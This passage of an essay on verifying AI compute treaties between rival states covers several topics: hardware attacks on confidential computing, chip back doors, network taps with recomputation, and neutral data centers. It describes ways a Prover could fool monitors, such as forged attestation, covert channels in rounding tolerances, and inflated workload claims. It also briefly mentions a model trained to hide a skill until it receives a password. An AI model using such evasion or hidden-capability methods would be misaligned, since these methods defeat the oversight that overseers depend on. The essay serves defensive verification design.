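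Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the cost range for Battering RAM and WireTap. Intel confirmed that both attacks can put its attestation keys at risk. They affected older servers, but TEE.fail worked on current ones. The TEE.fail researchers also used the stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential computing. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker with such keys can run AI workloads with no enclave protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", the AI chip's own proof of what it is and what it runs.

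The equipment for each attack costs no more than $1,000, the entire budget RAND assigns to an SL1 attacker. A state would have the researchers' skills, though an amateur would not. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). This is an obstacle for a thief who sneaks into a data center, but the Prover already has the server and its operating system.

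A single stolen key could compromise both the integrity of the reports and the Verifier's confidentiality. The Prover could continue its forbidden training run for the other 265 days while sending the Verifier false but validly signed reports of translation work. It could also use a fake enclave to obtain the Verifier's test questions and prepare the model to pass.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that such physical attacks remain out of scope and lists the affected products, which include the Xeon 6. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors that can add protection, and had urged customers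 to guard their machines. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

A hardware redesign could stop this type of attack, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for one. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Cloud providers have little reason to pay for slower machines when they already restrict physical access to their data centers and don't plan to attack their own customers, so states that want better hardware may have to pay for it themselves.

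*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) showed that software alone can extract the secret at the root of attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so restricting physical access would not have prevented the attack. Flaws may also remain unnoticed for a long time in systems that outsiders can't easily study. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it works before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

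Despite these attacks, attestation still makes cheating harder and stops many attacks by outsiders and ordinary employees. An agreement between friendly states, or one about commercial models, might reasonably accept it as one source of evidence. For a rival's military data hall, though, a signed report from today's chips is weak evidence unless somebody other than the Prover also controls access to the servers.

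### Can a state trust a chip its rival made?

Even a perfectly guarded server may contain a chip with a back door from the factory. The danger depends on who made the chip. If the Prover's own industry made it, the Verifier has to worry that it signs false reports, as an American inspector would when relying on reports from Huawei chips. The Prover has to worry about leaked secrets if the chip comes from the Verifier's industry, as with American chips in a Chinese data hall.

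Inspecting finished chips can't settle these worries, because imaging an advanced chip destroys it, and finding nothing wrong with a sample doesn't show that the other chips are safe. Harack and colleagues add that the companies that design and make the best chips won't let a rival watch production, because their processes are among their most valuable secrets. If all of this is true, neither state can safely base its verification on a leading-edge chip from the other.

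Imaging is the hardest problem to overcome. In theory, a laboratory could photograph the top layer of a chip under a scanning microscope, strip it off, and repeat this for each layer, but Harack and colleagues find it unclear whether this would work for an advanced chip. The laboratory would then have to compare the images with the intended design, which Baker and colleagues call hardware design attestation and list as an open research problem. Inspectors have better prospects with older chips, because their features are much larger and a single-layer chip can be imaged reliably.

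As with sealed servers, random sampling works well against widespread changes, so it helps the Verifier more than the argument suggests. To hide a tenth of the hall's work with altered chips, the Prover would need about 1,000 of them among its 10,000. If a laboratory could recognize the alteration, taking apart 50 random chips would miss all of them with a probability of only

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or half a percent. But if the Verifier's industry has hidden one leaking chip in the shipment, the same 50 chips would include it only half a percent of the time. Harack and colleagues warn that a single altered chip inside a pod could expose large amounts of unencrypted data, and they consider it infeasible to rule this out by inspecting finished chips.

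The cheapest way to hide a back door may be to put it in the design, so that every chip contains it. Examining one chip could then be enough to find it, but only if the laboratory knew what the design was supposed to look like. A maker's secrecy therefore weakens the other two kinds of inspection as well. Publishing the design would help. Baker and colleagues call for open, thoroughly vetted designs for the parts of a chip that handle startup, enclaves and tamper protection, which leading manufacturers would then have to adopt.

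For now, manufacturers would very probably refuse to let a rival state's engineers inspect their production. TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, and NVIDIA both owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their home governments would treat such a visit as an economic and perhaps a military threat. A way of checking production without revealing those secrets would change this, but Harack and colleagues describe only what such a method could achieve, not how it would work.

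### Building simpler chips together

Rival states could avoid the problem of chipmakers' secrets by making chips together on an older process. Engineers from both states would agree on the design, watch production and take apart random samples. The INF Treaty is a rough precedent, since work on its monitoring equipment began years before the two sides signed.

The drawback is that jointly built chips would be slower. Each new production process has made chips more complex but also much faster, and AI chips have benefited more than most. If, for illustration, a jointly built chip were ten times slower, the Prover would need 100,000 of them to do the work of its current 10,000 chips, along with far more electricity, and no state would rebuild its AI industry under those conditions.

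A small security processor is a much better candidate for joint production, because it only has to store keys, check signatures and keep logs. It can be made with an older manufacturing process that both states can inspect, and the extra cost per server would be modest. Joint production therefore answers the argument only if the states no longer have to trust the AI chip itself.

### Guarding the servers

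The physical attacks all require direct access to the machine, so guards could prevent them without any change to the chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a server's attestation also carry an endorsement from the organization that houses the server. A customer could then reject a technically valid report from a machine in a private home. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the reports of all chips in a data center with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. Aarne says much of the technology exists but nobody has standardized it, so a treaty can't yet simply refer to it.

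A respected cloud company's endorsement has some credibility in commerce, but under a treaty, the Prover's endorsement would be no more credible than its own certificate for the building. The states would therefore have to control the guards, cameras and seals jointly.

Liveness pings could make guarding more effective. Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. If the Prover had to take a server offline to prepare the attack, pings sent every few seconds would reveal the interruption. But a hall of this size may lose about ten chips a week to ordinary failures, and each repair gives the Prover an excuse for hours of missed pings. The Verifier would have to treat every server that stops responding as suspect until somebody has checked its seals, and ideally issue it a new key.

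Custody must also begin early. If the Prover had a server to itself for one afternoon before the inspectors arrived, it could have extracted the key and could then forge the machine's reports despite any later seals. This is another reason to track chips from the factory and install them in front of inspectors. Guards work well against the cheap attacks of 2025, but they can't remove a back door or repair flawed software, and they don't address the argument about rival chips.

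### A guard beside the AI chip

Another proposal is to put a trustworthy processor next to the AI chip, on the assumption that nobody can verify the chip itself. Petrie and colleagues call such systems flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. That processor applies the agreed rules, while the AI chip does the fast arithmetic. Harack and colleagues point out that the AI chip is then outside the trust boundary, which is the set of components that must be trustworthy for the verification to work. The Prover could therefore keep using the fastest chips available, whoever made them.

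In the Prover's hall, the secure processor would sit between an AI chip and the rest of the machine. It would let through only approved programs, log the work it passes on, and encrypt model weights before they leave. A back door in the AI chip could still corrupt a calculation, but any data it sent over the normal links would have to pass through the secure processor. The two states could build this processor together using an older manufacturing process, which would avoid both the imaging problem and the problem of manufacturers' secrets.

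"Flexible" refers to the rules, which the states could change by updating the processor's software. Suppose they lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations because algorithms have improved. They could agree on a new program, sign it with a key from each side and install it without replacing any hardware. The same processor could require a license that both states renew regularly, and slow the AI chip down if the license expires. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise one government could use the licenses to shut down a rival's data centers in a crisis.

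FlexHEG still needs physical protection. If the Prover can reroute the AI chip's connections around the secure processor, the processor will record only the work that still passes through it, so the two chips need a shared enclosure that resists tampering or at least reveals it. A malicious AI chip might also send signals through radio waves or its power draw, so the racks still need their shielding. The secure processor also has to keep up with some of the fastest existing data links, which is difficult on an older production process.

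Harack and colleagues describe flexHEG as more speculative than confidential computing, which is already on the market. FlexHEG also requires changes to the hardware around the AI chip. Baker and colleagues group it with network taps because both monitor the chip's traffic from outside. They expect that some versions of flexHEG could be added to existing servers, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware. The simpler versions offer less control over what the chip does, but states could install them without waiting for a new generation of chips.

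## Monitoring devices outside the chip, and re-running the work

FlexHEG puts a secure processor beside every AI chip. It may be easier to leave the chips alone and monitor the cables that connect the hall to the outside world. The Verifier would record what goes in and out, choose some of the recorded work at random, and have machines it trusts rerun that work to check whether the results match. Specialists call this recomputation.

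Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system for two rival states. MIRI published it as a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. A popular account of the same design calls it the Glass Perimeter, because only light in glass fibers passes between the two sides' electronics.

### From a fingerprint to a verdict

The Prover first closes off its AI chips so that data can enter or leave only through a few declared fiber links, each with a network tap. When the Prover's military model answers a question, the tap cuts the data stream into slices, hashes each one, and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. It does this without identifying where the answer starts or interpreting its contents.

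The hashes leave through a fiber with a splitter, a piece of glass that directs part of the light into a second fiber, giving the Prover its own copy. The Prover computes the same hashes from its records to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Both sides record the arrival times themselves. A rigged tap could also hide a signal in the exact timing or color of the light. To prevent this, a relay that belongs to the Prover converts the light to electricity and back, and another splitter lets the Verifier check that the relay changed nothing.

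Meanwhile, the Prover stores the full traffic and writes a manifest listing what each slice contains. Perhaps months later, the Verifier picks slices at random and sends its choice through a one-way link. The Prover must then produce the data behind the hashes of those slices, along with the model weights and the settings needed to repeat the work. It can't prepare a false record at this stage because the Verifier already has the hashes.

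The data go to a sealed room, which Cankaya would put inside the Prover's own data center. It contains at least three computers: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the work. A screening program then applies the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If the work passes, the output can be just the hashes of the slices they checked.

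A Prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the Prover may have lied about the work or something may have broken, so the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate when the computers disagree with each other. A rigged computer could disagree on purpose and leak one bit to the Verifier each time, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a limit for such faults.

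The Verifier can also return to old records with better software. A cheating Prover therefore has to deceive programs that nobody has written yet.

### What has to be secure

| Part | Who has to trust it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both sides | They control which device receives which data |
| Enclosure and wiring | Verifier | An unlisted cable would let traffic bypass the taps |
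| Network taps | Verifier | A rigged tap could leave out traffic |
| Sealed room | Both sides | It holds the Prover's secrets and produces the verdict |
| Small computers that compare results | Each side trusts its own | They decide whether the re-run matches |
| AI chips in the Prover's hall | Nobody | A re-run would expose a false result |
| AI chips that re-run the work | Nobody | They never receive the result they should match |
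| The Prover's manifest | Nobody | The computers in the room check it against the traffic |

Re-running a large model in the sealed room takes fast AI chips that neither side can fully inspect. To guard against rigged chips, Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted computer in control of the fast chips. This computer gives them the inputs but withholds the result that the Prover claimed. A rigged chip can't repeat a result it hasn't received, so it can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

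In the sealed room, programmable machines that belong to the Verifier handle the Prover's weights and data, so the room needs stricter protection than the hall. A slow leak from the hall is tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter. The room might hold only three racks, though, so guards can watch it far more closely than a whole data center.

This monitoring works only if the taps cover every link. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a tap in detail but assumed that someone else would secure the building against radio links and hidden cables.

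### Simple parts and older chips

The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough for both to inspect. The most basic splitter is two glass fibers fused together, with no software or transistors, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If a thorough inspection would destroy a part, technicians can replace it with a spare at short notice and let either side take the original to a laboratory.

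A tap contains far less circuitry than an AI chip. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap's logic can be simple enough for physical inspection if the tap only collects evidence and other machines do the complicated checks. Simple logic is also better suited to an older manufacturing process, whose larger transistors are easier to image, and it gives a laboratory less to compare with the design. A research prototype of a device that checks another processor's output needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers could try to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended.

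Cankaya still doubts that rival states will ever fully trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and they succeeded only with very simple chips. A tap on a fast link also needs a fairly complex signal processor to turn light into bits. An older manufacturing process makes the tap easier to inspect, but for these reasons the Prover still needs its own copy of everything the tap sends.

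Network packets have header fields that may contain almost any value, so either side could use them to send a hidden message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would have the device overwrite these fields with random numbers. Neither side would accept numbers chosen by the other, so each commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose honestly.

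### Three hundred checks

The Verifier can't afford to re-run everything. If a share p of the work segments is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one false segment. The formula doesn't include the total number of segments, so the chance is about the same for a hall with a million segments as for one with a billion.

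| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Random checks are very likely to catch a large violation. To break the limit of 10²⁶ operations, the Prover would have to hide 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations on top of its declared run, which is about half of what its 10,000-chip hall can do in a year. If segments contain equal amounts of work, five random checks would miss this only about 3 percent of the time. But if one answer in a million helps somebody build a biological weapon, 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding one.

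The formula assumes that the records cover all the work, that the Prover can't predict which segments the Verifier will choose, and that a check always detects a false segment. If checks detect only half of the false segments, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. Checks can also wrongly fail honest segments. If one in 1,000 honest segments fails because of a technical fault, a round of 300 checks has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

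A 95 percent chance of detection would be poor protection against a thief, who needs to succeed only once, but it is much more useful against a covert adversary. According to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who developed this idea, such a party has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If exposure would do the Prover 20 times as much harm as the gain it hopes for from cheating, any chance of detection above 5 percent should be enough to deter it. The amount of harm depends on politics. A state that expected a decisive military lead, or believed that its rival would not respond, might cheat even with a 95 percent chance of being caught.

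Cankaya mentions that a covert adversary could also improve its odds by rehearsing on a copy of the equipment until an attack works reliably, or by blaming a failed check on a malfunction. The two states therefore need to test the system for typical faults before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on an investigation that ends with a finding of either error or cheating.

### When honest results differ

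A re-run can give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software and the number of requests they process together.

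If the Verifier accepted small differences, the Prover could hide messages in them. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the Prover could encode a message by choosing among the tokens that the check would accept. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that even a strict statistical check leaves room for 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. The 10,000-chip hall would need about 46 days.

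*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the hardware model, weights, software, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the Prover has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions came from software routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found modern systems rarely use.

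Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several NVIDIA chips round numbers. In a test with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in one part of the model. Exact matching also helps detect some lies. For example, if the Prover secretly adds a request to a batch, the rounding of the other results will often change.

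The checks would take little computing power. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day takes about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also have to imitate the rounding. Re-running that many requests would detect a false-report rate of 0.1 percent with 96 percent probability.

These tests covered only inference on NVIDIA chips. Cankaya has not yet extended the program to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, and several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results in repeated runs on real chips. For training, *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) provides an important component, a way to reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

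Two complete training runs with different random starting weights produce different models, and both can be valid. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few training steps are reproducible, apart from rounding, if the starting state and the data are fixed. The Verifier can therefore check short segments. The Prover's 100-day run would divide into 144,000 one-minute segments, and 1,000 equally fast chips could re-run 300 of them in about 50 hours.

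But each segment needs a saved starting point. At two terabytes per copy of the weights, saving one every minute would take 288 petabytes. Hourly copies would take only 4.8 petabytes, but the Verifier would have to re-run an average of half an hour of training to reach a randomly chosen minute.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a similar procedure on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their software fingerprints the model at every training step and re-runs a few steps at random. In a reference run with the largest model, the software lengthened training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. With the same slowdown, the Prover's 100-day run would take up to 119 days. Liu and Sharma designed the method to make research reproducible. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of a disguised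 program on its own machine, which is a weak assumption when the trainer is a state.

*OVIG* (2026) considers exact replay difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, and instead checks whether differences in the results stay within the range that honest hardware produces. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* considers exact replay more feasible, because developers of frontier models already prefer reproducible routines for stability. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also re-runs selected segments of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, but the auditor sees the model's internal state, which the Prover could allow only in a sealed room.

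Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, might eventually make the room unnecessary. Cankaya's system overview cites a method that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. Proofs for larger models would take more computation, and the proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

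*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to tolerate imperfect matches when work is re-run. The Verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token in an output, because better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

### The traffic inside pods

Chips in a pod exchange far more data than the pod sends out. For inference, Cankaya would tap only the links at the edge of each pod, where questions, answers and files pass. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give figures of 2,000 tokens per chip per second and about 200 bytes of packaging per token. At those rates, the 10,000-chip hall would send out about 4 gigabytes per second, and the Prover would have to store almost 350 terabytes a day before compression. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues consider the cost of such storage negligible compared with that of a modern data center.

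Training is harder to record because pods constantly send one another large updates to the model. The Verifier could tap only the links into and out of the whole training cluster, or sample the traffic inside it. Sampling would require splitters that work on the fastest links without disrupting them, and engineers are still investigating whether this is practical.

Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the links themselves. A group of 128 chips would keep its fast internal connections but have very little bandwidth to the outside, enough for text but not for training updates. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and four bytes per token, the group needs about one megabyte per second. Sending a full update to a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 11 days. On its own, the group would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The restriction therefore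 suits a high compute limit, but a group could still train a smaller model without outside help.

Taps at the edge don't reveal work that stays inside. The Prover could claim that a translation job kept the chips busy all night when it took only half the night, and use the other half for forbidden training. Baker and colleagues list such inflated claims among the attacks that verification has to withstand. Re-running the declared job can help because it shows how much computation the job needs. The Verifier could then add up the declared work and see whether enough chip time remains for a violation.

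Power readings could make this accounting more precise. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the Verifier could re-run declared work on its own hardware, measure the energy used and compare it with the hall's consumption. No Verifier can do this today. Some uncertainty would also remain, because chips, firmware and cooling differ between sites. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a related check using measurements from an NVIDIA H200.

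Cankaya also suggests memory challenges. The Verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. The machine must return them faster than it could fetch them from elsewhere. If all the data are still there, they have overwritten any model hidden in that memory. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

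### Several sites, and computers nobody declared

If the Prover trains one model at two declared sites, taps at both can record the updates sent between them. Hashes of the data leaving one site should match hashes of the data arriving at the other, so the Verifier can link the two jobs and add their operations together. Newer training methods exchange updates only occasionally, which makes it easier to spread training over several sites. But this also leaves less traffic to record, and the work between two exchanges is a convenient segment to re-run.

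The Prover could try to disguise the updates as ordinary traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues don't limit hidden messages that enter a hall, because users' questions can contain almost anything. But two sites that train together must each send updates as well as receive them, and each site's outgoing traffic has to match a re-run. The weakness is again any tolerance for small differences, so exact matching is very valuable.

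Like seals, taps don't help against a hall the Verifier doesn't know about, and the design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues doesn't cover undeclared computers. The Verifier would still need the chip registry, satellites and intelligence to find them. If those fail, a clean result from 300 checks is not evidence about the country as a whole.

### Prototypes so far

Nobody has reported running the complete system at full scale. The tap designed by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues exists only as a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Much of the technology is already in use elsewhere. Stock exchanges record their network traffic with taps, and in 2020 researchers built a device that removes hidden messages from packet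 headers and timing at 100 gigabits per second, but neither had to withstand a hostile state that owned the building.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test verification equipment on two servers with a total of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. A government-funded research institute will run the servers and attack the equipment, and the results will be public even if they are unfavorable. The first version relies mainly on attestation, power readings and network statistics, and recomputation will follow within the project's 18 months.

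A progress review by Amodo, which Lucid Computing also summarizes, rates the algorithms as well advanced, but the security of the recomputing servers and the checks on tap installation as not on track. Organized attempts to break recomputation have not started. Lucid Computing says its own test will not produce a system fit for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices on the links and proving that technicians have installed each one correctly.

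## A neutral data center under joint control

To re-run secret work, the two states need a place where they can safely use the Prover's weights and the Verifier's programs together. Cankaya would use a sealed room inside the Prover's data center. Harack and colleagues prefer a separate building, the neutral data center. A third country or an international institution controls it, and both the Prover and the Verifier inspect and monitor it. It mainly runs checks that need secrets from both sides, such as a hidden test on a hidden model. Harack and colleagues point out that only this building strictly needs confidential computing. The Prover's halls can rely on devices that produce commitments, so the two states can concentrate their strictest security on a much smaller site.

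### From delivery to verdict

Suppose the Prover's 10,000-chip hall has sent out commitments all year, and both states have copies. The Prover must now deliver the committed data to the neutral data center. Before the first delivery, engineers from both states inspect the machines there and read the full checking program.

A courier from the Prover brings encrypted drives holding the two terabytes of weights, the training code and data, and the hall's records. A courier from the Verifier brings the encrypted test questions. Nothing enters or leaves unless both sides consent. Once the machine has attested that it is running the approved program, each state releases its decryption key to that machine alone.

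The machine decrypts the files and compares them with the earlier commitments. If they match, the program checks the records against the compute limit. It then puts the Verifier's questions to the model and scores the answers.

Only two bits leave the data center, one for each rule. For one-bit verdicts, Harack and colleagues suggest redundant signals, perhaps even flags visible from far outside the building. The machines then delete the secret data in a way both sides can verify. The simplest way might be to cut the power to the memory and shred the drives while both sides watch.

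Even one bit can reveal too much if the Verifier secretly chooses what it means. A dishonest test might pass or fail a model depending on whether the model can give the range of a certain missile. Twenty such results can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). The Prover can't read the test to rule this out, but Harack and colleagues propose letting it run its own program on the hidden questions inside the same machine, for example to confirm that they all concern biology. Limiting the number of tests per model would also help.

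The Prover could cheat by training the model to hide a skill until it receives a password. Such a model would match its commitments and pass the test. Harack and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and a more secure building would not fix it.

If the automatic checks are ambiguous, human assessors could examine parts of the data that the Prover agrees to show them, and report one bit per judgment. Microsoft and Huawei similarly let governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues mention banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years, or in extreme cases having them live at an isolated site. They would give assessors the most sensitive cases first, so that the assessors could do other useful work while the restrictions last.

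### Host, guards and the right to wipe

Each state would feel safest with the building on its own soil, where it could control which people and equipment get in and watch for signals coming out, but the other state would feel less safe for the same reasons. Foreign guards could protect the site as they protect an embassy, but the host's army could still seize it. Harack and colleagues therefore favor a host that is not strongly aligned with either side. They don't expect hosting to give a country much power, especially if there are several sites, so that no host can threaten to close the only one. A second site would also let the states repeat a check if one of them disputes the verdict.

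The two states jointly control the doors inside the data center. Because each can veto whatever enters, either can also block a check or an urgent repair, so the neutral operator would need some authority to set deadlines.

If the data center were completely air-gapped, neither government could tell whether someone had bribed or overpowered its guards. Like the Prover's hall, the building would therefore probably need a narrow outgoing channel for alarms, though this would add another route for an attack.

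A raid would do the most damage during a check, when the machines hold both the decrypted model and the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device with memory, without asking the other. Wiping an encrypted drive can be very fast, because destroying its 256-bit key makes two terabytes unreadable at once. Data in use are harder to protect, since the chips must process them unencrypted.

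A Prover that expected its model to fail the check could also abuse the right to wipe by wiping the machines and blaming a false alarm. The treaty could treat a wipe as an unfinished check and require the Prover to return with the same committed files. Repeating the check would be easy in a building used only for checks, because each side has copies of its own files at home.

### Moving training to neutral ground

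Harack and colleagues also consider using neutral data centers to train and run models. A model could then stay in the building where the checks take place, which leaves fewer opportunities to steal it in transit. The Verifier would trust such a site more than one the Prover runs, and would have fewer sites to monitor.

If the Prover left the agreement, it would also lose its chips in the neutral data center, which might hold, for example, a fifth of its computing power. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could raise this share gradually and in step with one another, so that each increase makes the agreement harder to abandon.

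Keeping a model at a few sites would also make its use easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart point out that the Verifier has to watch every copy to monitor inference, which may be possible only if the weights never leave a small number of sites. The Prover would have to show that even its own insiders can't take the weights out.

But this turns a small laboratory into a major strategic asset. A wipe could destroy a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a seizure could give the host thousands of advanced chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. States would probably do better to start with a building used only for checks, which would hold few chips and, most of the time, no secrets.

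### Whether anyone can build it yet

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought construction of a neutral data center could plausibly start immediately. But they saw security problems with "no publicly-known robust solutions", and expected joint verification to make those problems harder to solve. Several of their schemes depend on the data center, so they call developing it, or discovering that it is infeasible, a major crux for the future of AI verification.

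RAND was more optimistic in August 2026, when it judged that its secure inference data centers could already reach SL5 with proven technologies. This conflicts less than it seems to with the judgment of Harack and colleagues, who relied on a 2024 study in which RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time. The newer report covers a much narrower kind of building and assumes that one trusted owner runs it. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so RAND's confidence is based on the components, not on attack tests of a finished site.

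RAND's design divides the machines into separate zones and connects them with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. In a simple optical diode, one end has a light source and the other has only a detector, so nothing can travel back. Data diodes are already on the market, and BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises one certified at EAL 7+, above the highest standard level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Formal methods then provide mathematical proof that the rules for moving data between zones work as specified.

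Much of this would also work for two owners who distrust each other, but not all of it.

| Part of the design | With one trusted owner | With two rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zones | The owner decides what each zone may see | Each state has its own zone, and a third holds both secrets during a check |
| One-way links | The owner installs them | Both states inspect them and keep spares |
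| Fixed software | The owner approves each version | Both states must approve each version |
| Formal proofs | The owner decides what to prove | Both states can check the proofs, but must agree on what to prove |
| Restricted access | The owner vets the staff | Neither state's staff could pass the other's vetting |
| AI chips | The owner chooses a supplier it trusts | The states may have no supplier that both trust |

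Formal proofs are particularly useful between rivals, because a state can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But a proof covers only the design and the properties someone thought to specify. It doesn't show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the chip leaks no information through radio signals.

Comer and Young's similar plan allows delays and intermittent service, which would hardly affect a yearly check. A verification site also sends out far less data than an inference center, which must return whole answers to its users.

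The chips are the hardest part to adapt. NVIDIA has published a design for running one firm's model on another company's premises. The model's owner keeps control of the weights, the host company keeps control of its data, and both can check the protected environment. This is close to what the two states need, but it depends on confidential computing, which is vulnerable to physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a stronger alternative called the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and do all the computing inside, with a minimal interface to the outside. Nobody has developed one yet, and the two states would still have to agree on who makes it.

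Jointly built chips, which would be too slow for an entire AI industry, could be fast enough for the test. A model with a trillion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations per token. If the test has 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At a tenth of the speed of the Prover's chips, 100 jointly built chips would together perform about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and need

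2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) = 500 seconds

or a little over eight minutes. Re-running the training is much more demanding. Each minute of the Prover's 10,000-chip run would take the same 100 chips almost 17 hours, and 300 such samples would take about seven months. The states could therefore do the test on hardware they built together, but would need thousands of these chips, or faster ones that neither fully trusts, to check the compute limit.

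### Getting the model there

The Prover can carry its files to the site or send them over an encrypted link. At 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes take about 27 minutes to send. The 4.8 petabytes of hourly training copies would take 44 days, whereas a courier could bring them on 160 drives of 30 terabytes each. A courier therefore makes sense for bulky evidence that isn't urgent. It also suits an air-gapped site, which has no network link to attack. But someone could rob the courier or use any delivery to smuggle in a device.

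Encryption makes a theft in transit less serious. If the Prover's chips encrypt each finished model with two keys, one from each state, anyone who steals the model on its way to the neutral data center needs both keys to read it. The two keys are used together only in that data center, and the Verifier never receives the decrypted model.

The drawback is that the Prover must wait to decrypt the model. If the agreement collapses before the Verifier hands over its key, the Prover may never recover the model and would have to repeat the 100-day run. A state that feared a crisis might therefore refuse double encryption for military models and accept checks after the fact instead.

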